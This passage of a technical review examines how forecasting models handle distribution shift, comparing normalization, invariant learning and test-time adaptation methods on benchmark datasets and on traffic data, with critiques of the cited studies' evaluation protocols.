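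A harder test used a pendulum with an iron bob swinging above three magnets. Its basins interlock in a fractal-like pattern, so a tiny error can change which magnet the bob settles at. A reservoir computer with 2,500 nodes, trained on 100 trajectories from one basin, predicted the correct magnet in 67% of 90,000 tests. Choosing the magnet nearest the bob at the end of the observed stretch was correct in 47%. The 67% includes starts in the training basin, so accuracy in the unseen basins alone may be lower. In many settings, however, training on all three basins did not make the predicted basins more accurate, which suggests that much of the remaining error comes from the difficulty of the system.

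Both systems are symmetric, so each unseen attractor is a mirrored or rotated copy of the one in training. Norton and colleagues point out that their model did not reproduce the pendulum's symmetry exactly, because it turned one unseen resting point into a small cycle. Still, a system whose basins are not related by symmetry would be a stronger test.

### Unseen parameter values

An attractor can also disappear when a parameter of the system changes. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (Zhai, Grebogi and Lai, 2026) tests whether models can anticipate this. One of its systems is a food chain of a resource, a consumer and a predator, where the parameter K is the amount of the resource that the environment can support. When K is below 0.99976, the populations fluctuate chaotically forever, but above that value they fluctuate for a while and then the predator dies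 out.

Zhai and colleagues trained models at K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, with K as an extra input, and then raised K past the threshold. They compared reservoir computers with Transformers, the architecture most pretrained forecasters use. For each of the first three systems in the table, they trained 50 models of each type and made 20 forecasts with each. The error columns give the RMSE at the training values of the parameter.

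| System | Transformer error | Reservoir error | Transformer predicts collapse | Reservoir predicts collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 0.026 | 0.002 | 38% | 100% |
| Electrical power system | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Laser pulse in a cavity (Ikeda map) | 0.219 | 0.055 | 0% | 100% |
| Flame-front equation (Kuramoto–Sivashinsky) | – | – | 30% | 94% |

Even the Transformer's 38% success rate overstates its accuracy, because any predicted collapse within the search range counted as a success. In the food chain, the Transformers that predicted a collapse gave an average threshold of 1.150, compared with 0.99986 for the reservoir computers. Training the Transformers on 27 values of K instead of three did not help.

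Zhai and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. A reservoir computer is itself a dynamical system whose internal dynamics change smoothly with K, so its attractor can disappear too. The Transformer computes each value from a window of at most 512 past steps and can treat K as a minor adjustment to a familiar oscillation.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, however. Zhai and colleagues tuned the reservoir computer separately for each system but used one main Transformer configuration for the first three, although they also tried three other sizes. The Transformer was also 4 to 13 times less accurate at the training values, so some of its failure may come from a poorer model of the safe conditions rather than from poor extrapolation.

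### Pretrained models for dynamical systems

In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) pretrained a model on 20,000 synthetic chaotic systems and used it to forecast new ones zero-shot. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) introduces DynaMix, a model with about 10,000 parameters trained on only 34 systems. It combines several small recurrent networks and weights them by comparing the current state with the context window. On 54 new systems, DynaMix reproduced long-run behavior better than Panda, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, and it was about as accurate as the best of them over ten steps.

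When a model forecasts a new system, the context window already shows the behavior it has to continue, so the task is different from forecasting an unseen basin. Hemmer and Durstewitz came closer to testing an unseen basin with the Selkov system, which settles into a repeating cycle. DynaMix made correct forecasts from starting states outside the region the context covered. But those states led to the same cycle as the context, so the test covered only one basin.

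A simplified version of DynaMix shows how much a model can achieve by following the context. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, reduced it to a rule that needs only one number, α:

z(t+1) = c_next + α [z(t) − c_near]

Here c_near is the context point closest to the current state, and c_next is the point that followed it. The rule copies the context when α = 0 and makes nearby trajectories separate, as in a chaotic system, when α is slightly above 1. With α fixed at 1.006, its zero-shot forecasts were about as good as those of models trained on each system separately.

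This rule cannot predict a second valley. Suppose the context shows a ball at rest at x = −3.16, so c_near and c_next are the same point. With α = 0, a ball anywhere else jumps to −3.16. With α = 1 it stays where it is, and with α above 1 it moves away forever. No value of α creates an attractor at 3.16. Since such a simple rule competes with much larger models on the 54 systems, good results on that benchmark are weak evidence that a model can forecast unseen basins. For the Selkov system, Hemmer and colleagues had to refit α on an extra trajectory from outside the cycle to approximate that region better, and some mismatch remained.

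Zhai and colleagues also tested Panda and Chronos-2 on the food-chain series without further training. Panda forecast several cycles accurately on both sides of the threshold, but it did not reliably detect the collapse. Chronos-2 failed to reproduce the long-run fluctuations even under safe conditions. These results are single examples from one system, and the paper gives no success rates. The task is especially hard for a pretrained forecaster because just past the threshold the populations still fluctuate much as they do below it.

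### Real series with an unknown number of basins

The theorems assume a fixed rule and noise-free data, but real series meet neither condition, and nobody knows how many basins most of them have. A long record from one basin does not show whether another exists, so a low error on held-out data cannot rule one out. Göring and colleagues argue that most complex natural and social systems are probably multistable, citing examples from neuroscience, ecology, climate and finance. Yet only three of the 59 papers they surveyed used explicitly multistable systems, and only six used experimental data.

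A sudden change in a series can come from a temporary outside influence rather than a move to another basin. The quick rebound in US electricity demand after the lockdowns of spring 2020 suggests such an influence, because a system that had moved to a new basin would tend to stay there after the influence ended. Concept drift is therefore probably the larger problem for demand forecasts.

Libraries of known terms are also less useful outside physics, because nobody has a complete list of terms for a city or a brain. Göring and colleagues note that SINDy fails on many empirical datasets. Using a much larger library does not solve the problem, since many combinations of terms may then fit the same data. If a library fails even on the training data, this strongly suggests that important terms are missing.

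The Duffing experiments suggest that records of large disturbances are more valuable than longer records of normal operation. A power grid recovering from a major fault, for example, passes through states that it would not reach in years of normal operation. Operators can rarely cause such disturbances on purpose, but researchers in a laboratory can start a system far from its usual state and check where it settles.

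## Normalization, invariant learning and adaptation on the standard forecasting datasets

Researchers test most remedies for distribution shift on a handful of public datasets, using long forecast horizons. Instance normalization removes each context window's level and scale. Invariant learning looks for relations that hold in every period, and test-time adaptation corrects a trained model as true values arrive. Each remedy targets a different cause of error, so its gain is evidence of how much that cause contributes. On these datasets, normalization often cuts error severalfold, while the other two reduce the remaining error by at most about 30%, and often by only a few percent. Changes in level and scale therefore cause most of the accuracy loss in networks without normalization.

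The ETT datasets record the load and temperature of electricity transformers, hourly in ETTh1 and ETTh2 and every 15 minutes in ETTm1 and ETTm2. Electricity records the power consumption of 321 clients, Exchange has daily currency rates, and Weather has 21 variables measured every ten minutes. ILI is the weekly share of patients with influenza-like illness. Studies scale these data differently and forecast different variables, so the errors below are comparable only within a table.

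### How instance normalization works

Reversible instance normalization, or RevIN, has five steps:

1. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the context window x.
2. Subtract μ from every value and divide by σ.
3. Multiply by a learned number α and add another, β. This is the affine layer, and α and β are the same for every window.
4. Pass the result through the network g.
5. Undo step 3 on the output, then multiply by σ and add μ.

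Without the affine layer, the whole forecaster is

f(x) = σ g((x − μ)/σ) + μ

Now change every value in the context from x to ax + b, with a greater than 0. The mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ, so the normalized window is

(ax + b − aμ − b) ÷ (aσ) = (x − μ)/σ

The network receives the same input as before and returns the same output. Step 5 then gives

f(ax + b) = aσ g((x − μ)/σ) + aμ + b = a f(x) + b

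This property is called equivariance. It requires a positive a because the standard deviation of ax is |a|σ, so a negative a would flip the sign of the normalized window. The affine layer does not affect the result. Developers usually add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, so the equality is only approximate for windows that are almost flat.

If the true future changes in the same way, from y to ay + b, the error becomes a(y − f(x)). A pure change of level (a = 1) leaves the error unchanged. In the following example, the network outputs 0.5 for the normalized window −1, 0, 1.

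| Context | μ | σ | Forecast | Actual value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| 108, 110, 112 | 110 | 2 | 111 | 112 | 1 |
| 16, 20, 24 | 20 | 4 | 22 | 24 | 2 |

A model without normalization might have learned to forecast half the last value plus 5. It also forecasts 11 for the first window, but it forecasts 61 for the second, an error of 51. If the scale of the series doubles, the normalized model's error doubles too, so its error relative to the size of the series stays the same.

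The guarantee holds only once the whole context has moved to the new level. Just after a jump, the context might be 8, 10, 112. Normalized, these values become −0.59, −0.56 and 1.15, a shape that may never have appeared in training. With hourly data and a context of 504 readings, the context contains both old and new levels for three weeks after the jump.

### What normalization cannot correct

Equivariance is also a restriction, because two windows with the same normalized shape must get the same normalized forecast. Berthelier and colleagues illustrate the problem with a signal that saturates. Suppose a tank holds at most 100 liters and fills by 10 liters an hour. Readings of 60, 70 and 80 are followed by 90, but readings of 80, 90 and 100 are followed by 100 because the tank is full. Both contexts normalize to −1, 0, 1, so the network must produce the same output for both. The best compromise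 under MSE is 1.5, which gives forecasts of 85 and 105, each off by 5 liters. A network given the raw readings could get both right.

Normalization also does not correct for a changed P(y|x). In the earlier lockdown example, scaling the whole context by 0.9 turns the normal Monday forecast of 60 GW into 54 GW. That is 6 GW too high, the same error as without normalization.

The third limit is a level that changes between context and horizon. RevIN adds the context's mean back to the output, so the network itself has to produce any difference in level. Dish-TS, the method that Fan and colleagues propose, estimates separate levels and scales for the two windows:

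ŷ = ξₕ F((x − φ_b)/ξ_b) + φₕ

Here F is the forecasting network, φ_b and ξ_b are the level and scale of the context, and φₕ and ξₕ are the level and scale expected for the horizon. Small networks compute the two levels from the context, and each scale is the typical deviation of the context values from the corresponding level. During training, an extra loss term pulls φₕ toward the horizon's actual mean. Without this term, error rose quickly once the windows were longer than 168 steps.

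This flexibility weakens the guarantee derived above. In Fan and colleagues' version, each level is a learned weighted sum of the context values. Adding 100 to every value raises the level by 100 only if the weights sum to 1, which the method does not require.

The table gives the MSE of Autoformer, a Transformer that looks for repeating patterns, with each method. Context and horizon have the same length.

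| Dataset | Horizon | Plain | RevIN | Dish-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 24 | 0.082 | 0.044 | 0.039 |
| Electricity | 336 | 0.569 | 0.109 | 0.086 |
| ETTh1 | 24 | 1.451 | 1.245 | 1.018 |
| ETTh1 | 336 | 1.334 | 1.920 | 1.222 |
| ETTm2 | 24 | 0.834 | 0.794 | 0.651 |
| ETTm2 | 336 | 1.795 | 1.827 | 1.599 |
| Weather | 24 | 4.485 | 3.523 | 2.481 |
| Weather | 336 | 3.910 | 3.501 | 3.232 |

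Dish-TS beat RevIN in every case, which suggests that part of the error comes from level changes that can be predicted from the context, such as the change from Friday to Saturday. Dish-TS cannot help with changes that the context gives no sign of, such as the first day of a lockdown. RevIN did worse than the plain network on ETTh1 and ETTm2 at the longer horizon, although Fan and colleagues describe RevIN as an improvement.

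The size of these gains is uncertain. Fan and colleagues trained every network on unscaled data, and the plain networks barely converged on Electricity, so part of their error comes from failed training. They also report two different errors for Dish-TS on Electricity at horizon 336, 0.086 and 0.104. Using the second would shrink its advantage over RevIN from 21% to 5%. Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025) later left Dish-TS out of the main comparison in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* because it was unstable when forecasting a single series.

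### Which parts of RevIN matter

Berthelier and colleagues tested the parts of RevIN separately on PatchTST, a Transformer that cuts each series into short segments. They tested on both new dates and new series, such as electricity clients who were not in the training data. "Standard" normalization uses one mean and one standard deviation for the whole training set. All rows use a context of 168 steps and a horizon of 24, and the errors are MSEs.

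| Dataset | No normalization | Standard | RevIN | RevIN, loss on normalized values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 61.16 | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Solar power | 2.74 | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Traffic | 14.44 | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |

On Electricity, RevIN reduced error by a factor of 25 compared with standard normalization. But for clients in the training data, tested on new dates, it reduced error by a factor of only 2.4, from 20.56 to 8.52. Most of the 25-fold gain therefore comes from differences in size between clients rather than change over time. The baseline is also weak because it uses a single mean and standard deviation for all clients. Scaling each client by its own history would probably have removed much of the gap.

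The last column shows the effect of changing only the training loss. Ordinary training measures errors in original units, so large clients dominate the loss. Dividing the errors by each window's σ gives every window a similar weight. This cut the Electricity error by another 37%, even when Berthelier and colleagues scored the forecasts in original units.

The error on Electricity was 0.93 with or without RevIN's affine layer. RevIN was designed on the assumption that the gap between the statistics of context and horizon was roughly constant, so that a learned correction might capture it. Berthelier and colleagues show that the affine layer could not capture even a constant gap, because the final step reverses the layer's initial transformation and the network g still has to produce the gap. They then built a version whose output correction does not just reverse the input one. It cut error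 by 15% on artificial data with a constant gap, but it did not work on the real datasets, where the gap varied from window to window.

On Traffic, RevIN raised PatchTST's error by 12%. It also raised the error of the linear model DLinear by about 10%, so the problem is not specific to PatchTST. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that Traffic had little shift to begin with and that normalizing each window moved the training and test inputs further apart. The distance they measured rose from 0.32 to 0.92, but this measure depends on the units of the data, which normalization changes. Under standard normalization the distance was even larger, at 1.39, yet the forecasts were better. RevIN more likely raised the error by removing information, because a quiet road and a busy one can look identical after each window is normalized.

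### Invariant learning and unobserved drivers

Normalization targets changes in the inputs, while invariant learning addresses concept drift by training a network to rely only on relations that stay the same. *Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning* (Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2024) gives influenza as an example. Temperature has a stable effect on flu cases, but the number of hospital records is a less reliable guide because the share that involves flu varies by season. A network trained with the seasons as separate "environments" can learn to favor temperature.

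Time series pose two difficulties for invariant learning. Important drivers, such as a new epidemic or a change of policy, are often missing from the inputs, so the relation between the observed inputs and the future can change even if every true cause has the same effect as before. Most datasets also lack environment labels. Liu and colleagues propose a method, FOIL, to deal with both problems.

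FOIL assumes that an unobserved driver Z can only rescale and shift the whole horizon:

Y = α(Z) Y_suf + β(Z)

Y_suf is the part of the future that the inputs determine. To learn it, FOIL uses a surrogate loss, which normalizes the forecast and the true horizon, each by its own mean and standard deviation, and computes the MSE between the results. If the true values are 10, 20, 30 and the forecast is 1, 2, 3, both normalize to −1, 0, 1 and the loss is zero. This loss therefore doesn't penalize the network for missing a change of level that it could not foresee. A second, ordinary loss term keeps the network learning the level where it can.

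The assumption suits a shock that cuts demand evenly, but it fits the Boston lockdown less well because the shape of the daily load curve also changed.

FOIL infers the environments by repeating three steps:

1. Train a separate output layer for each environment on the windows currently assigned to it.
2. Reassign each window to the environment whose output layer fits it best.
3. Replace each label by the majority label among neighboring windows in time, since nearby windows probably share conditions.

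Meanwhile, the main network learns to keep its surrogate loss low on average and similar across environments. When the flu data was split into two environments, one contained mostly winters and the other mostly summers. The 2009 H1N1 pandemic contributed more to the winter environment, which is plausible because the pandemic resembled a flu season.

Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 85%. This figure is the average cut in MSE on ETTh1 against plain Informer, an early Transformer for long horizons that has no instance normalization. The gain depends heavily on the network:

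| Dataset | Cut with Informer | Cut with Crossformer | Cut with PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 81% | 62% | 31% |
| ILI | 76% | 80% | 27% |
| ETTh1 | 85% | 73% | 10% |
| ETTh2 | 78% | 60% | 11% |

PatchTST already normalizes each window, and it gains much less from FOIL than Informer does. At a horizon of 96 on ETTh1, PatchTST without FOIL had an MSE of 0.061, while Informer with FOIL had 0.088, so switching from Informer to PatchTST would have reduced the error more than adding FOIL to Informer.

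Comparing other methods applied to Informer isolates the contribution of normalization. IRM and EIIL are general invariant-learning methods. IRM needs environment labels, so Liu and colleagues divided the training period into equal segments to serve as environments. EIIL infers the labels itself. The table shows the MSE at a horizon of 96.

| Method | Exchange | ETTh1 | ETTh2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Informer | 0.782 | 0.965 | 3.070 |
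| IRM | 0.716 | 0.495 | 2.910 |
| EIIL | 0.540 | 0.673 | 1.252 |
| RevIN | 0.169 | 0.108 | 0.236 |
| EIIL with RevIN | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.343 |
| FOIL | 0.136 | 0.088 | 0.210 |

RevIN alone achieved 95% to 99% of FOIL's reduction in error. FOIL's error was still 11% to 19% below RevIN's, so the datasets may contain some concept drift that normalization does not remove. Removing the surrogate loss worsened FOIL's results more than removing the inferred environments did, so the environments are probably not the main reason for this extra gain.

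### Normalizing before treating concept drift

Zhao and two colleagues, who all also worked on FOIL, argue that a forecaster should handle changes in level and scale before concept drift, because a stable relation between inputs and future values is hard to learn while the inputs keep moving to new ranges. Their method, ShifTS, wraps RevIN around a component that uses other variables in the dataset.

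That component is based on the idea that the future values of related variables may determine the target better than their past values do. During training, ShifTS cuts each related variable, over the combined context and horizon, into overlapping slices as long as the horizon. It learns a weight for each slice, sets below-average weights to zero and computes the weighted sum of the remaining slices. The network learns to predict this sum from the context, and a small additional network uses the prediction to correct the forecast. When forecasting, ShifTS relies on the predicted sum alone because the future values are unknown.

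The next table shows Crossformer's MSE averaged over four horizons. Crossformer is a Transformer that models links between variables. SAN normalizes short slices of each window and predicts the statistics of future slices.

| Method | ILI | Exchange | ETTh1 | ETTh2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Crossformer | 3.705 | 0.819 | 0.254 | 0.937 |
| IRM | 2.248 | 0.846 | 0.201 | 0.878 |
| EIIL | 2.036 | 0.822 | 0.212 | 1.122 |
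| RevIN | 0.815 | 0.475 | 0.085 | 0.205 |
| SAN | 0.757 | 0.415 | 0.088 | 0.199 |
| FOIL | 0.735 | 0.497 | 0.081 | 0.206 |
| ShifTS | 0.668 | 0.470 | 0.076 | 0.194 |

These results support the proposed order. Without normalization, the invariant-learning methods did not reliably lower error, and EIIL raised it by 20% on ETTh2. RevIN alone achieved at least 95% of ShifTS's error reduction on every dataset. Adding the second component lowered error by a further 18% on ILI but only 1% on Exchange. FOIL looks weaker here than in its own paper, since it did slightly worse than RevIN on Exchange and ETTh2.

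The extra gain from ShifTS may come as much from supplying a missing input as from invariance. The gain was larger on datasets where the future values of related variables were more informative about the target's future values. Mobility data similarly helped lockdown forecasts by adding information the model lacked. With iTransformer, a newer network that also normalizes its inputs, ShifTS cut error by 14% on ILI, 15% on Exchange and about 5% on the ETT datasets. Zhao and colleagues left out Traffic and Weather because those series are nearly stationary, so the averages describe datasets with relatively strong shifts.

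### Correcting a frozen forecaster

Neither normalization nor invariant learning uses what happens after deployment. Test-time adaptation does. It leaves the trained forecaster F frozen and adds small correction modules before and after it:

ŷ = C_out(F(C_in(x)))

As true values arrive, the method adjusts the modules to reduce recent errors. Forecasts can always be checked against true values eventually, whereas the correct labels for an image classifier's predictions are rarely available after deployment. The delay depends on how far ahead the model forecasts. If it forecasts the next 96 hours, the first true value arrives after one hour and the last after four days.

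TAFAS, the first such method for forecasting, groups consecutive forecasts into batches whose length depends on the main cycle in the data. It adjusts its modules using the true values that arrive while the current batch is still running, along with all the true values for the latest batch whose horizons have all ended. It then redoes the part of each forecast that still lies ahead.

Medeiros, Sharifi-Noghabi and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, propose PETSA, which uses much smaller modules. It corrects a window by

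x_corrected = x + tanh(α x) W + b, with W = AB

where A and B are narrow matrices, so that W has few free parameters. For ETT data with a horizon of 720, TAFAS has about 3.7 million adjustable parameters and PETSA about 110,000. DynaTTA and COSA are two other methods, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, add a third called FAC. (They are a different group from the team behind the city traffic benchmark.)

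| Method | What it updates | Distinctive feature | True values it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAFAS | Input and output modules | Full weight matrices over time steps | Partial truth for the current batch and the latest complete batch |
| PETSA | Input and output modules | Small matrices, and a loss that also compares frequencies and local shape | As TAFAS |
| DynaTTA | Input and output modules | Adapts faster or slower according to the estimated shift | As TAFAS |
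| COSA | Output module only | Summary of past true values as an extra input | All values for the current batch, right after forecasting it |
| FAC | Input and output modules | Corrects each frequency separately | Latest complete batch only |

In Medeiros and colleagues' own tests, iTransformer's average MSE on ETTh1 fell from 0.557 to 0.541 with TAFAS and 0.538 with PETSA. DLinear on Weather went from 0.273 to 0.256 and 0.254. Wang and colleagues compared three methods using only complete batches, again with iTransformer as the frozen model:

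| Dataset | Horizon | Frozen | TAFAS | PETSA | FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 96 | 0.448 | 0.442 | 0.439 | 0.440 |
| ETTh1 | 720 | 0.701 | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.669 |
| ETTh2 | 96 | 0.264 | 0.262 | 0.260 | 0.256 |
| ETTh2 | 720 | 0.426 | 0.396 | 0.405 | 0.398 |
| Exchange | 192 | 0.184 | 0.180 | 0.182 | 0.177 |
| Exchange | 336 | 0.316 | 0.301 | 0.311 | 0.298 |

The gains in this table range from 1% to 7%. Hourly updates helped far more in the Melbourne lockdowns, where the shift was severe and the models had little training data. On the standard datasets, iTransformer already removes changes in level and scale, and the test periods contain no comparable break. A small gain there shows that little error remained for a small module to correct, but it is weaker evidence of how adaptation would perform in a crisis.

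### When the true values become available

Much of the dispute over these methods concerns timing. Wang and colleagues object first to the use of partial ground truth, the values observed before the forecast period ends. Suppose a model forecasts 192 hours ahead, and 96 hours later TAFAS uses the 96 new values to revise the second half of the forecast. An operator could instead make a new forecast at that point, with the same 96 values in the model's context window. Across several datasets and models, Wang and colleagues found that the new forecast was generally more accurate than the revised one. Part of the reported benefit of adaptation therefore comes from improving old forecasts that an operator would already have replaced.

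COSA has a more serious problem, which *DBCM* calls label leakage. It forecasts a batch, learns from all the true values for that batch, and moves on to the next. With its default update interval of 48 steps and a horizon of 96, the first batch contains forecasts that start at steps 1 to 48, and the last one runs to step 143. The next batch starts with a forecast for steps 49 to 144, but COSA has already learned from 95 of those 96 true values, which would not exist yet in real use.

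*Training on the Future* (2026) audits adaptation methods when true values arrive late. Delay made COSA less accurate on ETTm1 even with the settings in its released scripts. The audit also compared those settings with the code's defaults on two datasets, and each configuration was more accurate on one of them, by a statistically significant margin.

To avoid these problems, Wang and colleagues propose learning only from batches whose forecast horizons have all ended. TAFAS lost little accuracy on ETTh1 under this rule. The largest loss was for iTransformer at a horizon of 720, where the MSE rose from 0.659 to 0.676, and in most other cases the two versions were within 1% of each other. But the stricter rule slows adaptation. With a horizon of 720 hours and a common batch size of 97, a batch takes 34 days to finish. On Exchange at that horizon, no batch finished before the test data ran out,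 so Wang and colleagues had to drop the setting.

The ranking of methods also changes with the protocol. Medeiros and colleagues count 127 best results for PETSA and 88 for TAFAS. Under the stricter rule, TAFAS had the lower error in 42 of 50 comparisons on ETTh1, ETTh2 and the two longer Exchange horizons, and PETSA in seven. The differences are small in both papers, and each team was testing its own method against its rivals. The same caution applies to *DBCM*'s finding that DynaTTA often made forecasts worse than the frozen model's. The result is still plausible because DynaTTA has many settings that control how strongly it adapts, and poorly chosen values can make it adapt too much.

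### More aggressive adaptation on financial series

Overreaction is a particular risk when the data are mostly noise. In *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network on prices from 2000 to 2016 to predict whether the next day's price would rise or fall. They tested it on prices from 2020 to 2025 for two US stock index funds, SPY and QQQ, and the euro–dollar exchange rate.

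Unlike TAFAS and its successors, their methods do not use true values. The cautious version uses recent inputs to recalculate the means and variances in the network's internal normalization layers. The more aggressive version takes several gradient steps on those layers' learned scales and offsets to make predictions more confident and less sensitive to small changes in the inputs. The table shows the share of days on which each version predicted the right direction.

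| Version | SPY | QQQ | Euro–dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.4% | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| Recalculated means and variances | 49.8% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Gradient steps | 51.2% | 46.3% | 51.6% |

On QQQ, the gradient steps reduced accuracy from 50.3% to 46.3%, probably because greater confidence helps only if the original predictions are mostly right, and here they were right only about half the time. Over roughly 1,500 trading days, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the drop on QQQ is hard to dismiss as noise, but most of the other differences in the table could be noise.

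The significance tests are harder to interpret. On SPY, the gradient steps gave the highest accuracy but tested as significantly worse than no adaptation. Both results can be correct because the test compares losses, and confident wrong predictions can raise the loss even when accuracy improves. For the euro–dollar rate, Wu and colleagues describe the recalculated version as significantly better, but by their own sign convention the statistic means it was significantly worse.

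They also tested artificial shifts on ETTh1 and concluded that gradient steps work best when level and scale drift gradually. Their error table lists only one version for each kind of shift, so it does not show how large that benefit is. When the cycles changed abruptly, the forecasts were far worse than a simple baseline, even after the means and variances were recalculated.

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models*, describe the same tension for pretrained forecasters, which have to follow real changes without reacting to noise or outliers. They also warn that adaptation can make prediction intervals too narrow, a problem that point errors do not reveal. Developers often set the width of these intervals using a model's past errors, which no longer describe the model after it adapts.

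There is still little evidence on adapting pretrained forecasters while they are in use. According to Xie and colleagues, TAFAS had been tried on one such model, Chronos, in a single experiment by its developers, and nobody had evaluated DynaTTA on any. Bishi and colleagues tried a small adapter on weekend traffic, but it failed.

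## Pretrained forecasters on weekend and congested traffic

That adapter failed on San Diego weekends. Two pretrained forecasters were less accurate on those weekends, even though a standard measure of shift rated them the mildest change in the dataset. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy came on Saturdays, probably because the models' five-day context contained no earlier Saturday. A second study found that when traffic switches between free flow and congestion, the models' prediction intervals are much too narrow, although their point forecasts are about as accurate as those of a simple lookup table.

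### Nine shifts on three road networks

Bishi and colleagues applied Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM 2.5 zero-shot to three Californian datasets. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY contain traffic speeds recorded every five minutes, at 207 detectors in Los Angeles and 325 in the San Francisco Bay Area. LargeST-SD contains traffic flow recorded every 15 minutes at 716 detectors in San Diego. Both models forecast a detector's next 12 readings from its last 512, which means forecasting one hour from about 43 hours of data in the speed datasets and three hours from 128 hours in LargeST-SD.

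Each dataset has three shifts: from weekdays to weekends, from peak hours (7 to 10 a.m. and 4 to 7 p.m.) to other hours, and from most of the detectors to a separate cluster elsewhere in the city. Each shift is a difference between two parts of one test period, and degradation compares a frozen model's error on the two parts. Neither of the two models was trained on the "before" condition.

### What a severity score measures

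Operators would like to know which shifts are dangerous before the errors arrive. One common approach is to measure how far the new readings differ from the old ones and to investigate the largest differences first. Bishi and colleagues tested this with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which for two distributions P and Q is

W₁(P, Q) = ∫₀¹ |F_P⁻¹(u) − F_Q⁻¹(u)| du

Here F_P⁻¹(u) is the value that a share u of P's readings fall below. For two samples of equal size, the calculation consists of sorting both, pairing their readings in order from lowest to highest, and averaging the gaps within the pairs. The table shows this calculation for a detector with four readings a day.

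| Day | Readings in order of time | W₁ from the weekday | Readings after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | 100, 300, 200, 400 | 0 | −1.34, 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 |
| Half the traffic | 50, 150, 100, 200 | 125 | −1.34, 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 |
| Same readings at other times | 300, 100, 400, 200 | 0 | 0.45, −1.34, 1.34, −0.45 |

On the day with half the traffic, W₁ equals the difference between the two means, 250 − 125 = 125. The two are equal whenever every quantile moves in the same direction, so W₁ on raw readings mostly measures a change of level. Instance normalization removes that change, so the network receives the same input as on the weekday. The rearranged day has a severity of zero, but a forecast that repeats the weekday pattern is wrong by 200 vehicles at every reading.

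### Severity and degradation

The table gives the severity score and degradation for all nine shifts. The scores are in miles per hour (mph) for the two speed datasets and in vehicles per 15 minutes for San Diego, so they are comparable only within a dataset.

| Dataset | Shift | W₁ | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekend | 4.3 | −2% | −5% |
| METR-LA | Other detectors | 5.5 | +19% | +21% |
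| METR-LA | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28% | −36% |
| PEMS-BAY | Other detectors | 3.5 | −20% | −20% |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekend | 4.2 | −51% | −48% |
| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak | 7.4 | −53% | −55% |
| San Diego | Weekend | 55.1 | +29% | +8% |
| San Diego | Other detectors | 92.6 | −26% | −26% |
| San Diego | Off-peak | 142.2 | −34% | −35% |

Among the six changes of time, error rose only on San Diego weekends, which have the lowest score in their dataset. The off-peak shift has the highest score in every dataset, and both models became more accurate under it in all of them. Neither model lost accuracy in seven of the nine settings, although the San Diego result for other detectors changes sign when the researchers draw the clusters differently.

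To compare the datasets, Bishi and colleagues divided each score by the highest in its dataset and averaged the degradation of the two models. The rank correlation between severity and degradation was −0.47 (p = 0.20), meaning that random orderings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero a fifth of the time. With nine settings, chance could plausibly explain any correlation weaker than about 0.7 in either direction, and these nine come from only three datasets in one field. The results therefore show no reliable link between severity and degradation, whether positive or negative.

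The correlation is negative because the off-peak hours have the highest scores and are easy to forecast. Without the three off-peak settings, the same figures give a correlation of +0.14. Replacing degradation with the loss of skill against a historical average, which accounts for some hours being easier to forecast, gives +0.02. A moderate positive link remains possible, and Bishi and colleagues cite a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and the loss of pretrained models across separate datasets.

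They say the raw distance did not predict degradation because normalized forecasters are equivariant, so their errors do not grow when a whole series moves to a new level. That is only part of the explanation. If level and scale were the whole problem, a distance computed on normalized windows should have predicted degradation better, but its correlation with degradation was −0.56. Like the raw distance, it ignores the order of the readings, so it cannot detect that the rush hour has moved or disappeared.

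The weekend failure was much clearer in the ranking of the models. On San Diego weekends, the historical average beat both pretrained models. Chronos-2 fell from second place on weekdays to fifth of six, and its skill against the historical average dropped from about 0.35 to −0.21. Five of the 15 pairs of models changed order. An operator who had chosen Chronos-2 by its weekday error would have had more accurate weekend forecasts from the historical average.

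### Why the loss falls on Saturdays

Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays but only 2% higher on Sundays. For TimesFM, error rose by 34% on Saturdays and fell by 10% on Sundays. Bishi and colleagues don't explain this contrast, but the context length may explain it. At noon on a Saturday, 128 hours of history go back to 4 a.m. on Monday. They cover five working days and one Saturday morning, so continuing the weekday pattern is a natural forecast. By noon on Sunday, the context includes a full day of weekend traffic.

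Normalization cannot correct this error, because on Saturday most of the context is still at weekday levels. Dish-TS addresses this shift between context and horizon. The shift also explains why the loss grows with the horizon. A forecast for the next 15 minutes can stay close to the last reading, but at three hours ahead the loss reaches 51% for Chronos-2 over the whole weekend. Weekend speeds did not cause this loss in the Bay Area, presumably because traffic without congestion stays close to one speed all day.

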